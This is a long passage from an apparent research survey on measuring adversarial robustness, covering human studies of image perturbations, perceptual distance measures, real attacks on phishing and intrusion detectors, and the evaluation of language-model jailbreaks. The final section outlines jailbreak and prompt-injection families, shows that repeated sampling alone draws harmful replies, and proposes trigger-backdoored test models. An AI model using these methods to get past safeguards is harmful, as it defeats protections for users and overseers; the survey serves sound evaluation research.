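People can notice a change to an image and still give it the same label. For example, most people will still call a badly blurred photograph of a dog a dog. Conversely, a faint change to a tiny, unclear picture of a deer might make it look more like a horse, although the two versions are very similar. Whether people would keep the original label determines whether a model's changed answer is an error. Noticeability matters when an attacker has to get an image past a human inspector.

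### Just-noticeable changes

An early experiment by Mahmood Sharif, Lujo Bauer and Michael Reiter (2018) tested whether people still give a perturbed image its original label. According to Sen and colleagues, people sometimes gave different labels to two perturbed thumbnails that were equally far from the original in ℓ0, ℓ2 or ℓ∞. Sen and colleagues object that the experiment covered only these three norms and used low-resolution pictures. In a normal-sized picture, people notice a change long before it alters the label they give.

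Their own experiment measured how strong a perturbation had to be before people noticed it. They recruited 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, and kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks. Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation step by step until they noticed a difference. They could go back to the original at any time. Of the ten perturbation patterns for each photograph, two came from attacks on the neural network Inception V3, and the other eight changed areas such as a central box, scattered dots or the animal's eyes.

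If a norm matched what people notice, every pattern on a given photograph would become noticeable at about the same size under that norm. In the table's three comparisons, the median sizes were far apart. Pixel values range from 0 to 255.

| Photograph | Norm | One pattern | Another pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | ℓ1 | one-step attack: 1,068,581 | 96 scattered pixels: 8,928 |
| Macaw | ℓ2 | PGD attack: 1,049 | every pixel: 4,402 |
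| Cat | ℓ∞ | box of 8 × 12 pixels: 35 | box of 101 × 101 pixels: 12 |

A further comparison rules out all the other pixel norms at once. If a pattern changes s values by the same amount a, its size is

‖δ‖ₚ = a × s^(1/p)

Two patterns with the same s should therefore become noticeable at the same a, whatever p is. Sen and colleagues compared two patterns on the cat image that each changed 288 red values. The median a was 62 when the changed values were scattered and 37 when they were around the eyes, where people tend to look, a difference that no pixel norm can account for.

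Changing more pixels can make a perturbation harder to see. In the panda image, participants noticed a change to a large central box at a median of 6 steps, but did not notice a change to the whole picture until a median of 9.5 steps. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the box stood out against the black and white fur.

They also rejected three other measures: earth mover's distance, which compares the distribution of pixel values in the two images; structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and local structure; and the distance between a neural network's internal representations of the two images. The pixel 3-norm came closest. Its value when participants noticed the change varied least between patterns and participants, but it still varied considerably. The study used only three photographs, so this is weak evidence for replacing ℓ2 with the 3-norm.

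### Ratings of visible damage

A distance measure that does not match visible change exactly may still be a useful approximation. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) studied how useful such measures are, using ratings from 18 people in a laboratory with controlled lighting. They applied six attacks at five strengths to 12 ImageNet pictures, producing 360 perturbed images. Participants saw each one beside its original and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible).

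The researchers then compared the average ratings with three norms and 15 measures from research on image quality. The table shows the absolute values of some of the correlations. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the images. For the other column, the researchers first fitted a curve to convert each measure into a predicted rating.

| Measure | Correlation after curve fitting | Rank correlation |
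|---|---|---|
| Most apparent distortion (MAD) | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| ℓ2 | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| ℓ0 | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.517 | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that norms are unsuitable and that image-quality measures are a solid alternative. Their results support this for ℓ∞ but much less for ℓ2, which has a higher rank correlation than 13 of the 15 alternatives. ℓ2 ties with PSNR because PSNR is calculated from the ℓ2 distance, so both rank images of the same size in the same order. They differ in the other column only because the fitted curve suited one scale better than the other.

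ℓ∞ probably did badly because it gives the same size to an attack that changes one value by 20 and an attack that changes every value by 20. The correlation mixes six attacks that spread their changes differently, so it does not show that ℓ∞ is a poor guide to visibility within a single attack.

The good result for ℓ2 also comes from six similar attacks, which all use gradients to change pixel values. None rotates, recolours or blurs the picture. ℓ2 failed when Sen and colleagues tested patterns with very different shapes. It therefore seems to be a reasonable guide to visibility among similar pixel attacks but a poor one across different kinds of change.

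### Distances computed by a neural network

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares how a neural network responds to two images. Each layer of a convolutional network produces a grid of positions, with a list of numbers at each position. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, calculate the distance as follows:

1. Run both images through the same network and record the output of each layer.
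2. Scale the list of numbers at each position to an ℓ2 length of 1.
3. At each position, add up the squared differences between the two lists. Average these sums over the layer.
4. Add up the averages for all the layers and take the square root.

Suppose a network has one layer with four positions, and the images differ at only one of them, where the lists are (3, 4) and (4, 3). Scaling each list to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so the squared differences add up to 0.08. The average over the four positions is 0.02, and the distance is its square root, about 0.14. If the second list were (6, 8), the distance would be 0, because scaling removes differences in overall strength.

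Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPIPS on Mechanical Turk with seven attacks at three strengths each. Participants saw two images for one second each, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between, then said whether the images were the same or different. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. Participants answered "different" for only 4.1% of identical pairs.

An attack's average LPIPS distance, computed with the early ImageNet classifier AlexNet, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of "different" answers. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS matched the answers better than ℓ2 did. The seven attacks included warping and recolouring, so this is a harder test than that of Fezza and colleagues.

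However, the figure of 0.94 is based on averages for whole attacks, so we can infer little from it about single images. If half the participants notice the change in every image from one attack, and all of them notice it in half the images from another, both attacks get the same visibility score. LPIPS could match these scores well and still misjudge many individual images.

The study also provides a way to compare budgets across perturbation types, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose small, medium and large budgets so that each size was about equally visible for every attack. Of the five existing attack types, each tested on a classifier trained against it, ℓ2 was the strongest at equal visibility. The two new attacks, which search within an LPIPS budget, were stronger still. Kaufmann and colleagues calibrated ImageNet-UA differently, by checking whether people still recognised the picture,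 so the two methods could produce different budgets for the same attack.

#### When the measuring network can be attacked

An attack with an LPIPS budget can measure distance with the classifier under test or with a separate network. Using the classifier under test makes scores hard to compare, because the same budget allows different images for each model. A classifier whose internal outputs change sharply after tiny pixel changes would limit the attacker to smaller changes. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid this in their main tests by using AlexNet to measure distance for every attack.

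Even a distance computed by a separate network can fail to match what people see. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) points out that learned perceptual distances are themselves vulnerable to attack. An attacker might find an image that looks very different from the original to people but is only a small distance from it. Measured robust accuracy would then be too low, because the test would count failures on images that should have been outside the budget.

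The opposite error makes robust accuracy too high. In Sen and colleagues' experiment, the PGD attack on the macaw became noticeable at a median network distance of 13.6, compared with 1.8 for scattered red dots, probably because the attack targeted Inception V3, the same network used to measure the distance. A budget of 1.8 would have excluded many adversarial images that people could not tell from the original.

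Laidlaw and colleagues' human study included images from their two LPIPS attacks, which gives some protection against these errors. But those attacks searched for images that fool a classifier. A stricter check would search for the most visible changes that still have a small LPIPS distance, then show the resulting images to people.

### Small changes that alter the right answer

If a perturbation changes what the picture shows, a model that keeps its original answer is wrong, but robust accuracy still counts that answer as correct. Muthukumar and colleagues therefore describe robust accuracy as a measure of stability, not correctness.

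Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the model that led the RobustBench ranking in April 2026 with 73.71% robust accuracy. Under AutoAttack at the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 in ℓ∞, the model failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three people and the language model GPT-4 labelled the perturbed versions of those images and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people also labelled the originals.

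The researchers called a perturbed image valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one rater chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (28% of the model's failures) were invalid. For 39% of these, most raters made the same mistake as the model, for example because the picture now seemed to show another animal. The rest no longer showed any clear object.

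To reach 100% robust accuracy, a model would have to give all 727 invalid images their original labels, although people could not reliably see the labeled objects in them. Excluding these images raises the evaluated model's score from 73.71% to 79.49% (7,371 of 9,273).

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate average human accuracy on the full set at 90.46%, assuming that people would correctly label every image the model got right. They also trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data, and the trend suggested that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. The similarity between the two figures could be partly luck. All three human participants belonged to the research team. The attack had also searched for images that fool the model, so perturbations designed to fool people might lower human accuracy further.

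The attack produces different images for each model, so correcting the scores by removing invalid images would require human labels for each new model. Bartoldson and colleagues cite an ImageNet study by Guy Gaziv and others, which found that perturbed images fool people more easily when the attacked network is robust. Ordinary networks often fail after changes that mean nothing to a person, so invalid images probably make up a larger share of robust networks' failures.

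### Projected Displacement

Muthukumar and colleagues propose Projected Displacement (PD), a measure aimed at label preservation. Unlike a norm, which assigns a perturbation the same size regardless of its direction or the image, PD is high only if the perturbation moves the image towards examples of another class.

The exact version of PD assumes that someone knows the correct label of every possible image. From an image x, a direction is unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the correct label. PD measures how far a perturbation moves in each unsafe direction, divides that by the distance at which the label first changes in that direction, and takes the largest result. A perturbation that changes the correct label always scores above 1, so a perfect classifier is robust to every perturbation that scores 1 or less. This is not true of every perturbation within a large norm budget.

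Nobody knows all the correct labels, so the practical version uses 50 training images from each class. For each stored image z of a different class, it calculates

(movement of δ in the direction from x to z) / (half the distance from x to z)

and takes the largest value, counting movement away from z as 0. The factor of one half is a rule of thumb, because the label changes somewhere before the image turns into z.

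For example, suppose x is the two-pixel image (0.2, 0.2) and the only stored image of another class is (0.8, 0.2). Half the distance between them is 0.3. Brightening the first pixel by 0.15 scores 0.5, while brightening the second pixel by 0.15 scores 0, although both changes have the same size in every Lp norm. If x were (0.6, 0.2), half the distance would be only 0.1, and the same change to the first pixel would score 1.5.

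#### What it separates

Muthukumar and colleagues compared safe and unsafe changes to ImageNet pictures. The safe changes were 30 types of corruption at five strengths, which they assumed would preserve the label. The unsafe changes turned a picture into one from a different class. The table shows the results for a photograph of a lionfish, with corruptions at the highest strength. DreamSim is a learned distance trained on human similarity judgements. Scores in different columns are on different scales.

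| Change | ℓ∞ | PD | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of another class | 0.90 | 3.30 | 0.64 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Motion blur | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| JPEG compression | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Brightness | 0.47 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Fog | 0.61 | 1.87 | 0.49 |
| Snow | 0.82 | 2.53 | 0.53 |

ℓ∞ barely distinguishes noise from a different picture, while PD gives the different picture more than six times the score. PD is less successful with brightness, fog and snow, which all score above 1. A test with a limit of 1 would exclude them, even if people could still recognise the lionfish.

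PD does not need a pretrained network or human ratings. Its limits are linear conditions on δ, so existing attacks can easily keep their images within them. One variant counts only pixels in the main object. In one example, a background change scored 1.4 under ordinary PD and 0 under this variant.

#### Where it falls short

The unsafe changes in this experiment replaced the entire picture, so they were much larger than the changes that confused Bartoldson and colleagues' raters. PD with a limit of 1 would probably not detect those subtler changes, which makes it less useful for excluding small, harmful changes than for allowing large, harmless ones. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation within 8/255 in ℓ∞ has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74, so its PD score can exceed 1 only if a stored image of another class lies within an ℓ2 distance of about 3.5. Otherwise, PD would allow every perturbation in the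 standard budget, including those that changed the label people gave the image.

Muthukumar and colleagues also re-tested six ImageNet models from RobustBench, limiting both the ℓ∞ size and the PD score to 16/255, or about 0.06. The robust accuracy of the best model rose from 25% to 32%, and that of the weakest from 4% to 17%. They take the increase as a sign that the PD limit excludes unsafe perturbations. But a limit of 0.06 is far below 1, so it also excludes many safe ones, and an extra limit on the attacker cannot lower true robust accuracy. They ran the ordinary ℓ∞ attack and then moved its images inside the PD limit, which may have made some successful attacks fail. They acknowledge that an attack designed for PD would often give a lower, more accurate estimate of robust accuracy.

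They also state that PD is not meant to rank two changes that both preserve the label, so it cannot show which of two blurred pictures looks closer to the original and does not replace perceptual distances such as DreamSim. They add that it cannot identify images unlike anything in the training data, because a perturbation can move far in a safe direction and still get a low score.

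## Evidence from practitioners and attacks on deployed systems

Most of the tests described so far give the attacker the model's gradients or thousands of queries, and require each perturbation to be small. Evidence on whether real attackers work this way comes from surveys of practitioners, logs from deployed detectors, and incident records.

### What outsiders can access

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders can see and change in their systems. They recruited unpaid participants between April and July 2023 through personal contacts, social media and online groups for AI practitioners. The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions, and 201 people answered all of them. About half of the participants had models in production.

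The most common arrangement, reported by 32.8%, lets outsiders send inputs and see the outputs, but not the model or its training data. Another 25.1% give outsiders no access at all, and 7.4% accept inputs without showing any output. A white-box attack needs both the model and a way to send inputs, and only 4.1% give outsiders both. If access to the model isn't required, the figure rises to 34.6%.

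The table compares the number of queries that practitioners allow with the number that black-box attacks need, according to an earlier survey of 11 attack papers.

| Queries | Practitioners who allow this many | Papers whose attack needs this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
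| Unlimited | 15.6% | |
| No answer | 19.1% | |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker. For query limits, the mismatch between research and practice is real but smaller than the table suggests. Most of the attacks in the papers need between 100 and 1,000 queries, and few practitioners set a limit in that range. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works under any higher limit, which covers 24.1% of the participants. Cutting the attack to a handful of queries would raise that share to at most 44.4%.

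White-box access may also be more common than the 4.1% figure suggests. Almost half of the participants (48.1%) fine-tune models made by someone else. If the original model is public, an attacker can use it as a substitute for the fine-tuned version.

Practitioners' inputs also differ from those used in research. More than half of the participants work with inputs of 10 to 1,000 features, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Of the participants, 37.8% rely on an expert in the subject, and an attacker may need similar expertise to know which changes are plausible.

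The survey covers only access that the practitioners know about, and its sample leans toward Europe and North America. Access did not depend on how much the participants knew about AI security, so many of the limits probably exist for reasons other than security. Grosse and colleagues warn against relying on query limits in a security assessment, because a company can easily change them.

### What attackers did to a phishing detector

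Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), including researchers from Meta and the security company Norton, compared research with practice more directly in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They reviewed all 88 papers on attacks on machine learning or defences against them that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% considered only neural networks and 63% used images, while only 5% considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Only 20% ran experiments on real systems.

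To see what attackers do, the team examined a commercial detector that uses several image classifiers to recognise phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and passed 9,174 uncertain cases to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that could be adversarial examples. Most of the rest looked unlike anything in the training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

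The 100 pages used simple tricks, often more than one at a time. The most common were restyling the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23), cropping (20) and leaving the name out (16). Phishers have used tricks like these for decades to defeat software that reads text in images. The researchers found no sign of gradient-based optimisation, but acknowledge they can't rule it out from the images alone.

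A more serious limitation is that the sample includes only pages on which the detector was uncertain. A well-optimised attack would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the page would never have reached the analysts. The study is therefore good evidence that attackers use simple tricks, but it does little to show that they use nothing else.

These tricks also don't fit the usual test categories. Replacing a logo would exceed any small norm budget. Corruption benchmarks include blur, but they apply it to the whole picture, whereas a phisher can blur only the logo. A useful test would apply ordinary edits to the parts of the page that identify the company.

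In *Multi-SpacePhish*, Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti (2024) found that realistic changes to phishing websites that required few resources degraded detectors by 3% to 10%. Apruzzese and colleagues also report that people with expert knowledge easily fooled malware detectors whose designers had prepared for such attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025) models an attacker without access to gradients as one who tries random changes and keeps the best. Comparing this attack with the gradient-based one shows how much gradients help the attacker.

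### The model is one part of a system

An attacker usually has to get past more than a classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers in Facebook's defences against spam. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour, such as acting too fast. Only the fourth examines the content of a post, and the neural networks that researchers usually study are mostly used there.

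A black-box attack that sends thousands of slightly different images could fail at the first layer, no matter how weak the image classifier is. A blocked spammer doesn't learn which layer blocked the post, and the response may come late or vary between identical posts. The case study describes the design but doesn't measure how many attacks each layer stops, so it can't show how much protection a more robust classifier would add.

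*Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (2025) tested black-box attacks on commercial online image classifiers. The attacks were less effective than in earlier papers, which had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. The study attributes the difference to common mistakes in the earlier experiments.

### Incident records

Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They found no incident that anyone had traced to adversarial examples or gradients.

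Such a search can miss many attacks, because a victim has to notice the attack, work out the cause and make it public, and the report has to contain the right keyword. If a model wrongly approves a fraudulent payment, the bank may record it only as fraud. The counts are also more than four years old.

Lists of "real-world" attacks can instead exaggerate how often attacks occur, because many of the best-known cases are researchers' demonstrations rather than crimes. In one experiment that Apruzzese and colleagues discuss, researchers made real self-driving cars stop by showing them phantom human figures. The experiment shows that the cars were vulnerable, but not that any criminal has used the method.

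In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) likewise find limited evidence of attacks outside research. They cite one survey of attacks on training data and another of attacks on recommender systems, neither of which documented a real case. The public failures they mention involved no optimisation. For example, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist posts by talking to it.

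An incident collection would be more useful if each entry recorded who carried out the attack, whether it harmed anyone, and how the attacker produced the input. Even then, calculating an attack rate would require an estimate of how many attacks go unnoticed.

### Measuring the attacker's cost

Papers usually measure an attacker's effort in queries. Apruzzese and colleagues use data from a 2021 contest to show that this measure misses part of the effort. Teams in the contest altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. The detectors returned a probability for each page. Four teams got every page past every detector, and the organisers ranked them by how many queries they used.

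| Rank | Queries | What is known about the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | two people, finished on day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | |
| 3 | 608 | one person, finished on day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | probably automated, with little human work |

The winners' attack used the fewest queries but was one of the most time-consuming, taking up to 84 person-days compared with 12 for the third team. These figures are upper limits, since the winners spent part of the contest waiting to see how others did. They had first planned an automated attack with many queries, but changed their approach because the leading team had used so few.

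Labour can easily cost more than queries. If a query cost one cent and a day's work $500, the third team's queries would have cost about $6 and its twelve days of work up to $6,000. For a criminal with those costs, the fourth team's method could be the best of the four, although it used about 31 times as many queries as the winners. It would no longer be the best if the detector blocked accounts that sent too many queries.

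In a talk about the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) said that only three of the 88 papers they reviewed gave a cost in dollars, and that none counted human effort. They suggest estimating labour from the time spent writing the attack's code, for example by using the dated changes in a software repository. This would miss time spent thinking and time spent on failed attempts that nobody saved.

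In a 2022 comment quoted in the paper, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that optimising an adversarial example takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable pattern. AI coding tools have since made that kind of engineering easier, so estimates of the effort an attack requires should be dated and repeated.

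### Network intrusion detection

An intrusion detection system monitors network traffic and alerts administrators to suspicious connections. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) explain why a perturbation that a norm allows may be impossible in this setting.

The detector receives a list of features calculated from the traffic, such as a connection's duration and the average gap between packets. Suppose a connection consists of 11 packets sent one second apart, so it lasts 10 seconds and has an average gap of 1 second. An attack that is allowed to change each feature by 10% could choose a duration of 11 seconds and an average gap of 0.9 seconds. But ten gaps of 0.9 seconds add up to 9 seconds, so no real connection has both values.

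Attackers have even less freedom to change other features. Flags and protocol numbers can take only certain values, and some features describe the target computer's replies, which the attacker doesn't control directly. Changing the destination address would send the traffic somewhere else.

Attackers also have to change the packets and cannot edit the features themselves. Each change can alter several features, sometimes in a direction that doesn't help the attacker. The modified connection must still work and carry out the attack. Many studies perturb the features directly and never check either condition.

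Finally, outsiders do not see the detector's output, because its warnings go to the administrators. elShehaby and Matrawy add that an attacker with enough access to read the warnings could use trial and error and would not need gradients.

They reviewed work published since 2022 and found three approaches that avoid some of these problems, each with a weakness:

- Blind changes to the traffic require no knowledge of the detector, but can make an attack easier to detect.
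- Attackers can try to infer the detector's behaviour from indirect signs such as response times, but these also vary for unrelated reasons.
- Attackers can train a substitute model, but the study that did this assumed that they had half of the target's training data.

#### Daily retraining

elShehaby and Matrawy also tested whether regular retraining weakens an attack. They trained three detectors on a public dataset of network traffic, attacked them with full access to the model and its features, and retrained them daily on a mixture of old and new data. Attacks based on up-to-date gradients greatly reduced accuracy. With gradients that were one day old, all three detectors had more than 90% accuracy, although the retraining had included no adversarial examples.

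They suggest that against a constantly changing model, a carefully optimised perturbation may be little better than random noise. Three days of data from one dataset are too little to support this in general, and results on images also suggest otherwise. Attack images made on a separately trained copy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model lowered the original model's accuracy by 23 points, far more than random noise usually does.

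Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) found in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers, that knowledge of the training data or training process can largely make up for lack of access to the model. An intrusion detection test should therefore include both an attacker who has an older or similar model and one who has no information.

#### Why the same researchers still use worst-case tests

In a second paper, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) give the attacker full access to the model and its features, though they call such access highly unrealistic. They reason that a detector that resists this attacker should also resist weaker ones.

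The study tested about 2,200 configurations and recommends a small network with one hidden layer and about 30 features. At a budget of 0.5, attacks succeeded against it less than 30% of the time, compared with more than 50% for deeper networks with adversarial training.

The reasoning holds only if the test finds the worst case. All three attacks in the study use gradients, and the paper attributes part of the small network's advantage to gradient masking. The network may therefore be much weaker against attacks that don't use gradients, as Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST model was. Blind changes to the packets, which the paper describes as the most practical attack, would test this result better than more gradient steps would.

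### When a robust model is worth its cost

Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers should study worst-case attackers with perfect knowledge, and that nobody can rule out a future attacker with the skill to use gradients. They object to treating such attacks as a company's most urgent risk without comparing costs and likelihoods.

Raff and colleagues put this comparison into a formula. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A, a fraction p of its inputs are attacks, and every attack succeeds. A robust model loses z in accuracy but makes no more errors on attacked inputs than on others. If all errors cost the same and training is free, the robust model is the better choice when

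z < A × p

With A = 95% and p = 1%, the robust model may lose at most 0.95 points of accuracy. Real robust models do worse than the formula assumes, because attacks still succeed against them fairly often. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary model has 99.5% clean accuracy and might have 0% accuracy under attack. Here, the robust model makes fewer errors only if more than about 7.3% of inputs are attacks. If an error under attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 0.8%.

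Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build robust models and should first consider cheaper protection elsewhere in the system. They make an exception where attacks are realistic and costly, as in fraud detection, because a criminal can move stolen money out of reach, whereas an honest customer may return a mistaken payment.

The formula treats p as fixed, but attackers respond to defences. Phishers have little reason to optimise perturbations while a blurred logo still works. If detectors learn to handle blurred and cropped logos, optimised attacks, which are rare today, could become worth the effort.

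## Measurement studies on language models

Tests of image classifiers limit the size of a perturbation because a large enough change would alter the right answer. Robustness tests of language models rarely have such a limit. Most check whether a model gives answers it should never give, such as instructions for making a weapon, which count as failures whatever the prompt was. The attacker can write a new prompt from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to.

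A useful distance would also be hard to define. Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning, while translating it changes every word but keeps the meaning. Counts of changed characters make more sense for tasks with a fixed right answer, such as spam filtering.

Researchers call a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards a jailbreak. In a prompt injection, the attacker instead hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page or an email. The changes to the input fall into a few broad families:

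- Added text puts extra words or characters around a request.
- Rewording keeps the request but changes its style or the story around it.
- Translation moves the request into another language or notation.
- Many-turn attacks spread the request over a conversation.
- Repeated sampling sends the same or nearly the same prompt many times, because a model's replies vary at random.
- Image attacks put part of the input into a picture, for models that accept pictures.

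Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, find that most prompts in the common test sets are short, in English and similar in structure, and that each test is a single request and reply. Simple rewording and translation have defeated models that did well on such prompts. Testing in more languages is difficult because researchers must speak them and the programs that grade the answers were trained mostly on English.

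### Whether these attacks can be measured well

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that robustness problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate since researchers turned to language models.

Attacks on language models are hard to define for reasons beyond the lack of a distance measure. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and no rule determines which prompts count as attacks. For example, if a user asks a model to repeat harmful text the user supplied, the output is harmful but reveals no new weakness. Some studies also let the attacker retrain the model, which would be pointless in a test of an image classifier because the attacker could train it to give wrong answers.

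Solving the problem is harder because text changes in discrete steps, so gradients guide the search much less well than they do for pixels. Automated searches usually optimize for a substitute goal, such as a reply that begins by agreeing to help, but a model can begin that way and still refuse. Rando and colleagues cite 2024 experiments in which people found better attacks than programs did. Automated attacks have since improved. *MetaPI*, a November 2026 benchmark, uses language models to write injections and strengthen them over several rounds. But with one GPT model as the attacker, only 29% of attacks succeeded because the model refused to write many of them, so a tester who used only that attacker would have overestimated the target's robustness.

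Companies update their models without notice, so a second team may be unable to repeat an evaluation result. Evaluation also depends on a judge of what is harmful, who can make mistakes.

The same paper sets out several replies. One is that researchers now face the real problem instead of a toy one, as Gilmer and colleagues asked in 2018. Another is that preventing jailbreaks could be easier than classification, because a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs in every context, whereas a classifier has to label guacamole "guacamole" and never give a cat that label. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. A third reply is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues answer that this is progress in the average case and that the worst case has barely improved.

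In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) propose that researchers make progress measurable by testing one narrow kind of harm at a time, such as the use of slurs, which a program can detect far more reliably than harm in general. They also propose using open models that do not change between studies.

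The most interesting proposal is to train a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. The tester then knows that a successful prompt exists and needs no judge to recognise success. If an attack finds nothing, the failure shows a weakness in the attack. Researchers usually check image attacks by giving them an unlimited budget, but this check does not work for language models, because even unlimited automated attacks often fail on models that people can break.

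Schwinn and colleagues accept that such tests could widen the gap between research and real threats. Deployed chatbots also rely on filters and user monitoring, which a test of the model alone leaves out. The hidden-key test is therefore better suited to comparing search methods than to estimating how safe a product is.

### Attack success rate and the number of attempts

The usual metric is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. In practice, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out, most papers report the share of goals achieved, where a goal is one harmful request from a test set. How many attempts each goal gets then matters a great deal. There are three common versions:

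- The one-attempt rate uses a single reply to each request.
- The best-of-N rate counts a request as broken if any of N attempts succeeds.
- The sample average takes many replies to each request and reports the mean success per attempt. It estimates the one-attempt rate with less noise, much as probabilistic robustness averages over random perturbations.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

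1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% for 10 attempts, 63.4% for 100 and 98.1% for 392, so repeated attempts make success more likely, as they do with random noise on images.

The average success rate per attempt does not determine the best-of-100 rate, because the formula applies to one request at a time and requests differ. For example, three models could each have an average success rate of 1% per attempt over 100 requests. If every request to the first model has a 1% chance, about 63 of them will succeed at least once in 100 attempts. If ten requests to the second have a 10% chance and the rest have none, about ten will. If one request to the third always succeeds and the others never do, the best-of-100 rate is still 1%.

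Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the spread between requests to predict the results of attacks that would be too expensive to run. They assume that the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to a small number of attempts. The share of requests that survive every attempt then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−a), where a comes from the fit. If 40% of requests survive 100 attempts and a is 0.4, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is

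40% × (100/1,000)^0.4 = 16%

so the success rate rises from 60% to 84%. In their experiments, predictions for 1,000 attempts from only 100 were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The model assumes that every request gives way eventually, so it could be badly wrong for much larger N if some requests are truly safe.

The ranking of attacks can also change as N grows. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, one that makes random changes to the prompt and one that uses a specially trained language model. The random changes had a lower success rate after one attempt but a higher rate after 15.

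Comparing a one-attempt success rate with a best-of-many rate is misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a paper that reported 89% success for its new method and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 attempts per request, while the older one had a single attempt. The new method varied the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, and the paper attributed the improvement to these settings. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models, the one-attempt rate stayed near 20% for all but the most random settings. More randomness gave more requests a small chance of success, and with 49 attempts per setting, the share of requests that succeeded at least once was much higher.

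They also sent Llama 2 160 requests from another study without any jailbreak, sampling 50 replies to each with high randomness. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was judged harmful. The best of 17 published jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model, with a different judge. Any new attack that uses many attempts should therefore have to beat repeated sampling as a baseline.

Some of those 160 requests were not harmful, such as a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, of the ten requests in the political activities category, answering one would clearly break OpenAI's rules, answering seven might, and answering two would not. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about safety, and it inflates both the 83% and the published figures.

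### Budgets in queries and computation

A best-of-N rate is measured with a budget of N attempts, the nearest equivalent to ε in image tests. Like final accuracy in those tests, it does not show how much of the budget an attack needed to succeed against each model.

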